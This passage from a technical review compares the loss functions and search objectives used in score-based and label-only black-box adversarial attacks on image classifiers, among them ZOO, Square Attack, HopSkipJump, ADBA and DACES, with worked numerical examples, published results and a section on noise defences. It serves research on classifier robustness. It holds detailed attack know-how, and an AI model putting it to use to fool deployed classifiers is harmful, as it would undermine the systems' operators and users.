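Every loss that depends only on p_t leads to the wrong choice here, including the Hamming relaxation and EMD with equal costs. The problem disappears when the model returns only labels, because these losses then track accuracy.

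Predictions this flat occur during attacks. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked a photograph that the Inception-v3 network classified as a bagel with 97.0% confidence, to change the label to "grand piano". When the attack succeeded, "grand piano" was the top class with just over 0.6%, and "bagel" had about 0.6%. Just across the decision boundary, the network would still have classified the image as "bagel", with a cross-entropy of about 5.1.

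An attacker who receives scores can also see the top label, so they don't need the sign of the margin to recognise success. The choice of loss matters because it guides the search until the attack succeeds.

Cross-entropy and the logit margin often steer the search in similar directions. Cross-entropy can be written as log(1 + e^(−s)), where

s = z_t − log Σ e^(z_k), summed over the wrong classes

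The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed maximum. It is at least as large as the highest rival logit and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. If one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, s is almost equal to the margin, so random search on a single image makes nearly the same decisions with either loss. The two losses differ more when many rivals share the remaining probability.

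### Why ZOO uses logarithms

ZOO estimates gradients one pixel value at a time and uses Adam to update 128 values per iteration. For a targeted attack, its loss is the highest log-probability of any other class minus that of the target class, with a floor at zero. The attack minimises the squared distance from the original image plus a constant c times this loss. Once the image is classified as the target, the loss is zero and the attack only has to reduce the distance.

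Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class a far higher probability than the others. The logarithm reduces this dominance without changing the order of the classes. Zhao and colleagues use the same loss and give the same reason.

For the bagel photograph, "grand piano" started with a probability of 0.0006%, so the margin between "bagel" and "grand piano" was 0.97 in probabilities and about 12 in logarithms. Lowering the bagel logit by a small amount reduces the logarithmic margin exactly as much as raising the piano logit by the same amount. With the probability margin, lowering the bagel logit has about 2,500 times as much effect as raising the piano logit. A search using the probability margin would therefore mostly lower the probability of "bagel", regardless of which classes gained, and would get almost no guidance towards "grand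 piano".

Limited numerical precision makes this worse. ZOO changes a pixel value by 0.0001 for each query. If that raised the piano logit by 0.0001, the piano's probability would rise by about 0.0000000006. Single-precision numbers near 0.97 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the change would disappear when the attacker computed the margin from probabilities. The logarithmic margin, which is near 12, would change by 0.0001, which is easy to detect at that size.

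The logarithm also affects the balance between the attack loss and the distance. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues set c to 10, and the successful piano image was at a distance of 3.425 from the original, so its total loss was about 11.7. With a margin of plain probabilities, the unchanged photograph would have had a lower total loss than the successful attack, at 9.7. With logarithms, the unchanged photograph's total was about 120. A larger c would correct the balance, but the margin of plain probabilities would still give weak guidance towards the target.

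The paper doesn't test the attack without the logarithm. In an experiment on the bagel photograph, Chen and colleagues removed three other techniques one at a time, such as starting with a coarse perturbation and refining it later, but always kept the logarithm. The attack's success rates show that the logarithmic margin works. On CIFAR-10, the version with Adam succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 96.8% of targeted ones. On 150 ImageNet photographs, its untargeted success rate was 88.9%, compared with 100% for a white-box attack.

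The argument for logarithms applies equally to cross-entropy, so it is a reason to avoid plain probabilities in targeted attacks but not to prefer the margin over cross-entropy. The argument is weaker for untargeted attacks on a single image, where p_t and its logarithm steer the search in the same direction.

### Targeted attacks and the changing rival

Square Attack, a random search that recolours square patches, minimises the margin in untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy of the target class in targeted ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a margin loss for targeted attacks, the highest score of any other class minus the target's score. They found that it needed more queries than cross-entropy, but give no figures.

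They hypothesize that the highest-scoring rival class keeps changing from one iteration to the next, so changes to the image tend to cancel each other out. They noticed the effect mostly on ImageNet, which has many possible rivals.

Random search can't fully cancel its own progress, because it accepts a change only if the loss falls. But it can give back part of what it gained on one rival while it reduces another. In this invented example, the target's logit stays at 1.0 throughout:

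| Stage | Logits of three rivals | Margin loss | Cross-entropy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.01 |
| After the first change | 4.5, 4.9, 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.85 |
| After the second change | 4.8, 4.7, 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.87 |

The first change lowers the first rival by 0.5, but the margin improves by only 0.1 because the second rival is now the highest. The second change lowers the second rival by 0.2 and raises the first by 0.3. An attacker who uses the margin accepts the second change because the highest rival falls from 4.9 to 4.8. With cross-entropy, the attacker rejects it because the loss includes all three rivals and their total has grown.

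Untargeted attacks don't have this difficulty, because just one wrong class has to overtake the true one. If the rival changes, that only means another class has become easier to reach. In a targeted attack, the target has to overtake every other class, or 999 of them in a 1,000-class problem.

With cross-entropy, the targeted Square Attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried against Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit of 0.05, using 4,584 queries on average. The next best of the five competing attacks averaged 6,662. Because this compares complete attacks, it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. With an L2 limit, the targeted Square Attack failed on 33.5% of photographs, while a competing attack, Bandits, failed on 24.5%.

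Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, build universal perturbations from scores. They assign the losses the other way round, using cross-entropy for untargeted attacks and a difference between two logits for targeted ones. The targeted loss is the cross-entropy of the true class minus that of the target class, which equals the target's logit minus the true class's logit. The rival is always the true class, so it can't change during the search. However, the difference can be large while a third class scores higher than both, in which case the attack hasn't reached its target. If the attacker doesn't know the true class, they substitute the highest-scoring class other than the target, so the rival can change during the search.

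### A test in which the two losses perform alike

Cai and colleagues did compare cross-entropy with the margin. Their attack, BASES, uses a set of surrogate models, networks the attacker can inspect fully. It computes a perturbation that fools a weighted combination of the surrogates, submits the perturbed image to the victim, and adjusts the weights based on the victim's scores. Each adjustment changes one surrogate's weight and takes two queries.

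The supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, with 20 surrogates and a VGG-19 victim. The two losses had similar success rates at each number of queries. The paper uses the margin because its sign is convenient.

The result is weak evidence about attacks like SPSA or random search, because the comparison concerned the loss on the surrogates, where the attacker has exact gradients, and not the loss computed from the victim's outputs. In a larger test on VGG-19, BASES reached a 95.9% success rate with an average of only three queries per image, so it relies mostly on the surrogates. The comparison also used only 100 images. At success rates around 95%, that gives each rate a standard error of about two percentage points, which could hide a small difference.

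The finding conflicts somewhat with what Andriushchenko and colleagues observed, since both attacks were targeted and used ImageNet. The type of search may explain the difference. BASES takes ten gradient steps on a weighted sum over 20 networks. The strongest rival class can differ between networks, so the sum can include several rivals even with the margin loss. Square Attack compares one network's outputs over thousands of small changes, which gives the strongest rival more opportunities to switch.

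These tests are several years old, and the target models were convolutional networks from before 2020. The margin loss is still in use, for example in the attack loop that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes.

### The objection to maximising an upper bound

Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is the wrong loss for an attacker in principle. Their argument starts from training, where the goal is to minimise the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods can't minimise this step function directly, so training minimises a smooth loss that is never below the error. Cross-entropy meets this condition if it uses base-2 logarithms, because a wrong label means p_t is at most one half, so −log₂ p_t is at least 1. If training brings the average loss down to 0.1, the error rate can't be above 10%.

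An attacker wants the error to rise, but raising an upper bound on the error does not guarantee that it will. If the loss goes up from 0.5 to 3, the error may still be 0. The paper concludes that an attack can maximise the loss and still fail to find an adversarial example when one exists. In the 1,000-class example, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the nearly uniform prediction over a successful attack.

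The paper proposes that the attacker maximise the highest rival logit minus the true logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. It proves that if the maximum over all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it is adversarial, and that otherwise no allowed perturbation is. Under this proposal, the defender should still train with cross-entropy, so the two sides optimise different quantities. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the argument.

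The paper correctly objects that the upper bound can, in general, be arbitrarily large while the error is zero, but this can't happen with cross-entropy when the number of classes is fixed. With K classes, a correctly classified image has a cross-entropy of at most log K, so an attacker who pushes it above log 10 ≈ 2.30 on a ten-class problem has certainly succeeded. In the paper's example, the loss tends to infinity only because the number of classes also tends to infinity.

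A high cross-entropy with a correct label also means that the image is close to a boundary. If the true class has probability p_t, the strongest rival has at least an equal share of the rest, so the logit margin is at most

log[(K − 1) p_t / (1 − p_t)]

With 1,000 classes and p_t = 0.0011, this is 0.095. The attacker has chosen the wrong one of the two predictions, but a small further change to the logits would make the first one succeed too. Whether a perturbation within the limit can produce that change depends on the network.

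The guarantee for the margin holds only if the attacker finds the true maximum, and searches on neural networks can end in local maxima with any loss. Because an attacker can check the label at every query, an attack that uses cross-entropy succeeds if the search passes through an adversarial example, even if cross-entropy is highest at an input that isn't adversarial.

Robey and colleagues tested their proposal with white-box gradients on CIFAR-10. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search towards each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the best margin. The table compares it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard cross-entropy attack, on ResNet-18 networks produced by three kinds of adversarial training. It gives accuracy under attack in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. "Best" is the version that did best on validation data, and "last" is the one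 at the end of training.

| Training method and version | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, best | 45.91 | 43.64 |
| PGD training, last | 39.45 | 40.21 |
| TRADES, best | 47.76 | 44.31 |
| TRADES, last | 42.92 | 40.97 |
| MART, best | 48.41 | 44.81 |
| MART, last | 41.55 | 41.22 |

On the best versions, BETA lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points more than PGD does. On the last versions the difference is smaller, and in one case PGD is the stronger attack. BETA also has the advantage of more steps, taking ten towards each of nine wrong classes, or 90 in total, while PGD takes 40. Searching separately for each wrong class could explain part of BETA's advantage even if the loss did not matter.

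Attacking cross-entropy finds most of the adversarial examples. The first network in the table gets 83.71% of clean images right. PGD, which attacks cross-entropy, reduces this by 37.8 points and BETA by 40.1, so PGD achieves about 94% of BETA's reduction. The remaining 2.3 points matter when measuring how robust a defence is. BETA measured robustness well on nine published robust networks, where its accuracy figures were within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks.

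In a query-based attack, BETA's separate search for each wrong class would multiply the number of queries by up to nine on CIFAR-10 and up to 999 on ImageNet. The ordinary margin, which always uses the wrong class that currently scores highest, needs no extra queries and has the same guarantee at its maximum.

### Cross-entropy summed over many images

Cross-entropy has another possible weakness in universal attacks, which add up the loss over many images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so in the worst case a perturbation could maximise the average loss by fooling a single image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the same risk as a "winner-takes-all tendency", where the perturbation causes very confident mistakes on some images and leaves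 others correctly classified.

Suppose an attacker compares two perturbations by their total cross-entropy on ten images. The first reduces p_t to one in a billion on one image, which gives a cross-entropy of 20.7, and leaves the other nine at 0.95, for a total of 21.2. The second reduces p_t to 0.1 on eight images and leaves two at 0.95, for a total of 18.5. The attacker chooses the first perturbation because its total is higher, although it causes only one misclassification and the second causes eight.

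Both papers solve this by capping the loss of each image:

capped loss = min(cross-entropy, β)

With β = 2.31 in the example, the first perturbation's total falls to 2.8 and the second's stays at 18.5, so the attacker now chooses the second.

Images whose loss exceeds the cap β stop contributing to the gradient. If β is at least log K, the cap affects only images that are already misclassified under the perturbation. A lower cap can also exclude images that the classifier still gets right. With ten classes and β = 0.69, for example, an image with a p_t of 0.4 contributes nothing, even if 0.4 is the highest of the ten probabilities.

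A margin loss with a floor at zero, as in ZOO, has a similar effect on fooled images. But it gives every correctly classified image the same weight, including those classified with very high confidence, which the perturbation may never fool. Capped cross-entropy gives those images little weight. The Hamming relaxation and EMD with equal costs need no cap, since p_t can't fall below zero.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) also advises against plain cross-entropy for universal perturbations. It attributes the lower success rates to cross-entropy's use of the logits of all classes, and instead limits the logits' values to balance the influence of different images. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider the use of all classes an advantage in targeted attacks on single images. Both claims may be right, since including every rival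 class prevents the switching problem on one image, while a loss summed over many images must also balance their influence.

Despite these warnings, plain cross-entropy has produced strong universal perturbations, including the best score-based ones in both *Decision-BADGE* preprints. Willmott and colleagues use it without a cap and submit each image only once or twice. Their untargeted perturbations fooled classifiers on the vast majority of MNIST and CIFAR-10 inputs and on more than 60–70% of ImageNet inputs.

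One likely reason is that the loss of a fooled image grows slowly. When p_t is close to zero, cross-entropy is roughly the logit gap between the true class and its rivals, so a loss of 20.7 requires a gap of about 20.7. A perturbation with a small size limit may not move the logits that far. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is also bounded, and in a two-class problem it is at most twice as large for a fooled image as for an image at the boundary.

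For winner-takes-all to do damage, the images also have to conflict, meaning that fooling some makes others harder to fool. They conflict less when a perturbation pushes all images into one class, as in *Decision-BADGE*. A step that makes the network more likely to classify one image as a frog often does the same for others, so giving some images too much weight does little harm to the attack.

How the attack turns gradients into steps can also matter a great deal. Shafahi and colleagues used white-box gradients and 5,000 training images to build universal perturbations, with a pixel limit of 8 out of 255, for a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Plain gradient steps reduced the network's accuracy to 42.56%, Adam to 13.30%, and steps that used only the sign of the gradient to 13.79%. Adam and sign steps both remove the overall scale of the gradient, but neither changes the relative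 weight of the images within a batch.

The success rates for plain cross-entropy don't show that a cap would be useless. A perturbation that pushes every CIFAR-10 image into one class can have a success rate of at most 90%, so a cap could have added at most about two points to the August result in *Decision-BADGE* and almost twelve to the one in the March version. The bounded losses in those tables did worse than cross-entropy on scores, but if the program fed logits to the Hamming relaxation, the result for that loss isn't evidence about the value of a bound.

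## Objectives for attacking a single input from labels

A universal attack gets a graded loss from labels by averaging over a batch of images. With a single image, all four losses stay constant until the label changes. Attackers have instead built a graded loss from the labels of many noisy copies of the image or from the image's distance to the decision boundary.

### Averaging labels over noise

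Suppose that the image is a single number x, and let h(x) be 1 if the classifier's label is "cat" and 0 otherwise. The slope of h is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where h jumps and has no slope. The attacker now queries copies of x with random noise between −μ and μ, all values being equally likely. The expected share of "cat" labels is

S(x) = (1/2μ) ∫ h(z) dz, taken from x − μ to x + μ

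If x increases slightly, this window gains a thin strip at its upper end and loses one at its lower end. The slope of S is therefore

[h(x + μ) − h(x − μ)] / 2μ

This formula uses the values of h but not its slope. It gives zero if the labels at the two ends of the window agree, and 1/(2μ) or −1/(2μ) if only one of them is "cat".

For a whole image and normally distributed noise w with standard deviation σ, the corresponding formula is

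∇S(x) = E[h(x + w) w] / σ²

where E is the average over the noise. Ilyas and colleagues derive the general form of this identity when they explain NES. Moving x only shifts the density of the noisy copies, and that density is smooth, so the derivative applies to the density and never to h.

In the first section's three-pixel example, the classifier returned "cat" at both x + δv and x − δv, so a loss computed from the labels was the same at both points. Suppose the attacker instead queries 50 noisy copies of each point and gets 41 "cat" labels at the first and 46 at the second. The shares of "cat" labels are 0.82 and 0.92, a difference of −0.10. Dividing by 2δ = 0.02 gives −5, and the gradient estimate is (−5, +5, −5). With α = 0.005, each pixel moves by 0.025 in the same direction as when the attacker had probabilities, but the estimate takes 100 queries instead of two.

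It is also noisy. With separate noise for the two points, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.067. Using the same 50 noise patterns for both points helps, as it does with batches of images. If five copies then change from "cat" to another label and none change the other way, the standard error falls to about 0.042.

The average of any of the two-valued losses depends only on the share, as it did with a batch. The share measures how close the image is to a boundary, relative to the size of the noise. It doesn't estimate the classifier's confidence, because if the classifier is 51% confident in "cat" throughout the neighbourhood, every copy gets the label "cat" and the share is 1.

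### The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues

Ilyas and colleagues use this share in place of the target class's probability. For each loss value, they query 50 copies with uniform noise of at most μ = 0.001 per pixel value. NES uses the loss at 50 points for each gradient estimate, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries. The attack's median of 2.7 million queries is therefore enough for roughly a thousand estimates.

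The noise is only a quarter of a grey level, so the share varies just very close to a boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat at this scale, the share depends on the component of the noise perpendicular to it, which has a standard deviation of μ/√3, or about 0.0006, regardless of image size. The share then rises from 2% to 98% over an L2 distance of about 0.0024. By comparison, changing every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by the full limit of 0.05 covers an L2 distance of about 26.

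The attack starts from an image of the target class, because starting from the original image would almost always give that class a share of 0. At first, the image may differ from the original by up to 0.5 per pixel value. The attack then alternates between tightening this limit, which pulls the image towards the original, and taking gradient steps that raise the target's share. If a step would lose the target label, the attack shortens the step. If that doesn't help, it loosens the limit and tries a smaller reduction. Tightening the limit keeps pushing the image back to the decision boundary, where the share is informative.

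Some services return a ranked list of labels without scores, and Ilyas and colleagues give photo-tagging apps as an example. For a list of the top k labels, they score a noisy copy by

R = k − rank of the target class

and average R over the copies. With k = 5, first place scores 4 and fifth place scores 0. A target that is missing from the list needs a score below 0, but the attacker can't see its rank and has to choose a value. This matters most when k = 1. First place then scores 0, so if a missing target also scored 0, the result would be constant.

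Suppose the target is third in 20 of 50 copies and fourth in the other 30, for an average score of 1.4. After a small step, it is third in 28 and fourth in 22, and the average rises to 1.56. The target's share of top labels would be 0 both times because it was never first. With ranks, the score can also change wherever the target swaps places with another class on the list. Using ranks should therefore reduce the number of queries needed, but Ilyas and colleagues tested the label-only attack only with k = 1, so they did not measure the reduction.

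### Distance to the boundary as the objective

Cheng and colleagues search over directions instead of images. For a direction θ from the original image x, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

For a targeted attack, the label at that point has to be the target class. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest g. Every direction it measures gives an adversarial example, so the search only has to make the perturbation smaller.

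Measuring g takes several labels. Suppose the label along some direction changes at a distance of 2.37. The attacker first queries at distances 1, 2 and 3 and finds the first wrong label at 3, so the boundary is between 2 and 3. A query at 2.5 gives a wrong label, which narrows the range to 2–2.5, and one at 2.25 gives the correct label, which narrows it to 2.25–2.5. Each further query halves the range again. After ten halvings in total, the attacker has used thirteen labels and the range is about 0.001 wide.

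Later measurements take fewer queries because nearby directions have similar distances. If the boundary in the next direction is at 2.34, the attacker starts at 2.37 and moves inwards by 1% at a time. The label becomes correct on the third query, at about 2.32, and six halvings then bring the range below 0.001, for a total of nine queries.

Cheng and colleagues' plot of g is continuous on the same three-layer network where a margin loss on labels was a step function. A small change in direction usually moves the crossing point only slightly. But g can still jump where a ray just touches the tip of a misclassified region, because a slightly different ray can miss the tip and meet only the next boundary, farther away. A coarse first search can also step over a thin region and return a distance that is too large.

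To minimise g, Cheng and colleagues compare its value at θ with its value at a slightly different direction, θ + βu, where u is a random vector and β = 0.005. They multiply the difference by u/β and average over 20 draws of u. One update therefore measures 21 distances, which takes about 190 queries at nine per distance, plus the queries for choosing the step size. The measurements have to be precise because dividing by β turns an error of 0.001 into one of 0.2.

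On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the attack reached an average L2 distance of 0.145 with about 134,000 queries. Boundary Attack, an earlier method that takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that stay adversarial, reached 0.150 with 220,000. A white-box attack reached 0.101. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, Boundary Attack had the smaller distance at about 140,000 queries, 0.221 against 0.237.

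The distance objective also works on models whose scores have no useful gradient. A gradient-boosted decision tree model adds up the outputs of many small trees, so its scores change only in steps. Cheng and colleagues attacked one with 98% accuracy on MNIST digits, and reached an average distance of 0.61 with about 5,000 queries and 0.55 with 32,000.

Attackers use many of their queries to measure distances that they only want to compare. *Sign-OPT* (2019) gets the sign of the difference between two distances from one query. Once the attacker knows g(θ), they can query the new direction at that distance. If the label is wrong, the new direction has already crossed a boundary, so its g is no larger. If the label is correct, its g is larger, unless the new direction crosses boundaries several times.

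### HopSkipJump and the direction of the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also minimise the distance to the original image, but they use labels to find out which way the boundary faces. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Starting from a misclassified image, run a binary search along the line to the original image and stop just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
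2. Query B random neighbours of that point and estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.
3. Move along the normal into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label is wrong, and return to the first step.

The estimate in the second step is

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u

where each u is a random direction of length 1 and φ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers that give partly random labels, likewise describes the estimate as the boundary's normal vector.

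In an example with two pixels, the boundary is a vertical line and everything to its right gets a wrong label, so the true normal is (1, 0).

| Random direction u | Label | φu |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | Wrong | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.60, −0.80) | Wrong | (0.60, −0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | Correct | (0.80, −0.60) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | Correct | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Average | | (0.79, −0.13) |

Multiplying by φ makes every vector point toward the misclassified side, so the first entries add up, while the second entries have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The four labels give a direction within ten degrees of the normal.

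Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient formula for noise-averaged labels, with one label for each random direction. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses 100 labels for each direction, 50 at each of two opposite points. In an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many directions it includes. For a flat boundary through the current image, spreading the same number of labels over 100 times as many directions makes the estimate's cosine with the true normal about eight times as large, even if each set of 100 labels would have measured the slope along its direction without error.

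The estimate works only close to the boundary. If the image is too far inside the misclassified region, all its neighbours get wrong labels and the estimate is just an average of random directions. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along the normal, so the binary search has to be very precise. For the L2 version, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright stop the search at a relative width of d^(−3/2). That takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, while estimating the normal takes at least 100.

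They also subtract the average of φ from each neighbour's value. If 80 of 100 neighbours get a wrong label, the average is 0.6, so wrong labels count as 0.4 and correct ones as −1.6. SPSA doesn't need this correction because it takes the difference between two opposite points, which cancels any constant.

This table gives the median L2 distance after a fixed number of queries in untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 classifier.

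| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 0.84 is about half a grey level per pixel value. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the search in a poor local minimum. This is possible because a distance objective, although graded everywhere, is not necessarily convex.

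### ADBA: comparing two directions without measuring them

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of comparing directions without measuring the distance to the decision boundary along each one. The attack uses an L∞ limit. Each entry of a direction is +1 or −1, and a perturbation is a direction multiplied by a strength. To compare two directions, the attacker queries both at the same strength. If only one gets a wrong label, the boundary is closer in that direction, so the attacker chooses it.

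Suppose the best direction so far succeeds at a strength of 0.40, and two new directions have their boundaries at 0.27 and 0.33. Both produce wrong labels at 0.40, so the attacker tries 0.20, where both produce correct labels. At 0.30, only the first produces a wrong label, so the attacker keeps it and records its strength as 0.30, although its boundary is at 0.27. The comparison takes six queries, whereas locating both boundaries to within 0.001 would take about 18. If neither new direction had succeeded at 0.40, the attacker would have discarded both after two queries.

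The attack makes the two new directions from the current best one by flipping the signs in one block of pixels for the first and in the next block for the second. It starts with large blocks and halves their size after trying them all. RayS, an earlier attack, uses the same scheme but finds the boundaries by binary search.

Wang and colleagues also work out which strength to test. Let a be the probability that a direction's boundary is below the tested strength. If the two boundaries are independent, the test separates the directions with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest at a = ½, when the tested strength is the median of the distribution. Each test then succeeds half the time, so a comparison takes two tests, or four queries, on average. In the paper's fitted distribution, boundaries cluster near the current best strength, so the median is higher than the midpoint. ADBA-md, which tests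 at the median, needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, while the midpoint version needed 4.3 to 4.8. ADBA-md made more comparisons because each success lowered the strength by less, but it still used fewer queries overall.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of six networks, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The ranges in the table cover the results across the six networks.

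| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ADBA-md | 99.5–100% | 198–686 |
| ADBA, midpoint | 98.9–100% | 237–794 |
| RayS | 98.8–100% | 470–1,244 |
| Sign-OPT | 17.6–42.5% | 2,253–3,944 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7–29.5% | 589–1,891 |

The comparison with RayS is the most informative because both attacks generate directions in the same way and differ mainly in how they compare those directions. ADBA-md used 37% to 58% fewer queries on average than RayS, at a similar success rate. These averages are approximate, since a second table in the paper gives slightly different ones for some networks, such as 652 queries instead of 629 for ADBA-md on a vision transformer.

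Wang and colleagues' figures for HopSkipJump look too low. They report that on ResNet-50 it stayed within the limit of 0.05 for only 12.7% of photographs. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran the L∞ version of the attack on a ResNet-50 and reached a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well within that limit. The two studies used different photographs, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues ran the version that minimises L2 distance and then measured the largest pixel change.

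*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) distinguishes ray-search attacks, which look for the best direction from the original image, from boundary-search attacks, which start with a large perturbation and move along the boundary. It reports that earlier ray-search attacks had not surpassed boundary-search attacks in query efficiency. The *ADBA* results suggest that ray search is more query-efficient under L∞ limits, but they are weak evidence if the *ADBA* experiments used the wrong version of HopSkipJump.

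### DACES: distance plus a penalty

Duwe's attack DACES, from a 2026 workshop of the computer-vision conference WACV, puts the label and the distance into one formula. The attack minimises

F(x̂) = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + penalty

where the penalty is 0 if the altered image x̂ gets a wrong label and a very large number otherwise. The search method, CMA-ES, draws a population of perturbations from a normal distribution, ranks them by F, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. Only the ranking matters, so any penalty larger than the distances has the same effect.

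If every candidate gets the correct label, all receive the same penalty and are ranked by distance alone. The search would then shrink towards the original image and away from the boundary. DACES avoids this by keeping the distribution centred on the original image and widening it each round until at least one candidate gets a wrong label.

The attacker can compute distances without querying the classifier, and DACES uses this to save queries. A typical population has 23 candidates. While the search is far from the boundary, DACES queries only the candidate closest to the original image and, if the classifier mislabels it, treats the rest as mislabeled too. Once the classifier labels that candidate correctly, DACES queries about six per round, and near the boundary it queries all 23. This allows 80% more rounds for the same number of queries.

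Duwe compared five attacks on 200 images per network, using 30,000 queries per image. One of them, CGBA, is a boundary-search attack that moves along semicircles. The score adds up the perturbation size over the whole attack, weighted by the number of queries, so lower is better. These are the scores in thousands for three of the attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Average, seven ImageNet networks | Average, four CIFAR-100 networks |
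|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 146 | 41 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 186 | 36 |
| CGBA | 378 | 79 | 103 | 304 | 32 |

DACES has the best average on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, and CGBA's score on the vision transformer is less than half that of DACES. The attacks also succeed on different images. Choosing the best of the five attacks for each ImageNet image gives an average L2 distance of 1.44, and leaving out DACES raises it to 2.26.

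The paper also reports a 100% success rate for DACES but states no limit on the size of a successful perturbation. The rate therefore isn't comparable with those in *ADBA*, because an attack that keeps enlarging its perturbations will nearly always change the label eventually.

### Newer searches for the same objective

More recent attacks mostly keep the distance objective but change how they minimize it. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual procedure as finding a boundary point and then refining its direction, and proposes a more efficient way to estimate the gradient's signs. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches in the compressed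 representation of an image-generating network. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, uses one or more images of the target class as guides.

An attacker can also save queries by getting directions from a surrogate, a network that the attacker can inspect. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* does this with budgets of 100 and 250 queries, and reports about five times the success rate of the attacks it compares against.

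### What replaces the loss, and what it costs

All these attacks use a label only to check whether an altered image succeeds. They get a graded objective from how often noisy copies of the image succeed or how far the image has to move to succeed. KL divergence, cross-entropy and EMD compare the classifier's output with a label, which adds no information here. An attacker who cares which wrong label results, as when EMD uses unequal distances between labels, can count only certain labels as a success.

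The attacker still has to choose a distance, but between images rather than model outputs, and this choice affects the search. For L2, HopSkipJump moves along the estimated normal to the decision boundary. For L∞, it uses only the signs of the normal's components and moves every pixel by the same amount.

Near a flat boundary, the frequency of wrong labels among noisy copies of an image contains the same information as the image's distance from the boundary. With normally distributed noise, 50% of copies get a wrong label if the image is on the boundary, 84% if it is one standard deviation inside the misclassified region, and 99.9% if it is three. Further in, the frequency barely changes as the distance grows.

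Batch averaging uses far more queries in total, though it solves a different problem. Yu and colleagues used about 80 million queries to build one universal perturbation for CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. On a different CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump reached a median L∞ distance of 0.023 with 1,000 queries per image and 0.008 with 5,000. With 80 million queries, an attacker could therefore run HopSkipJump on 80,000 images at 1,000 queries each, or on 16,000 images at 5,000 each. At ADBA-md's average query counts on ImageNet, the same total would cover more than 100,000 images.

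A universal perturbation takes fewer queries per image than attacking each image separately only if the attacker uses it on enough images. The attacker can also use it when there is no time for queries, such as on frames from a live camera.

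## Defences that change the scores an attacker's loss is computed from

Returning only labels slows attackers down, but it also withholds the confidence scores that honest users want, so some defenders return altered scores instead. Users mostly want to know whether the model is 62% or 95% confident, while an attacker needs to know whether a tiny change to the image moved a score from 0.620 to 0.619 or to 0.621. A modest alteration can therefore make the loss useless to the attacker and still leave the scores roughly usable.

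### Noise on the input or the output

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every image before passing it to the classifier. An attacker who compares an image with a copy moved by a small random step μu then measures

L(x + μu + νv₁) − L(x + νv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random draws. Over short distances the loss is roughly linear, so the effect depends on the ratio ν/μ. If u is also normally distributed, the difference has the wrong sign with probability arctan(√2 ν/μ)/π. This is 4.5% when the noise is a tenth of the attacker's step, 30% when the two are equal, and 49% when the noise is twenty times as large.

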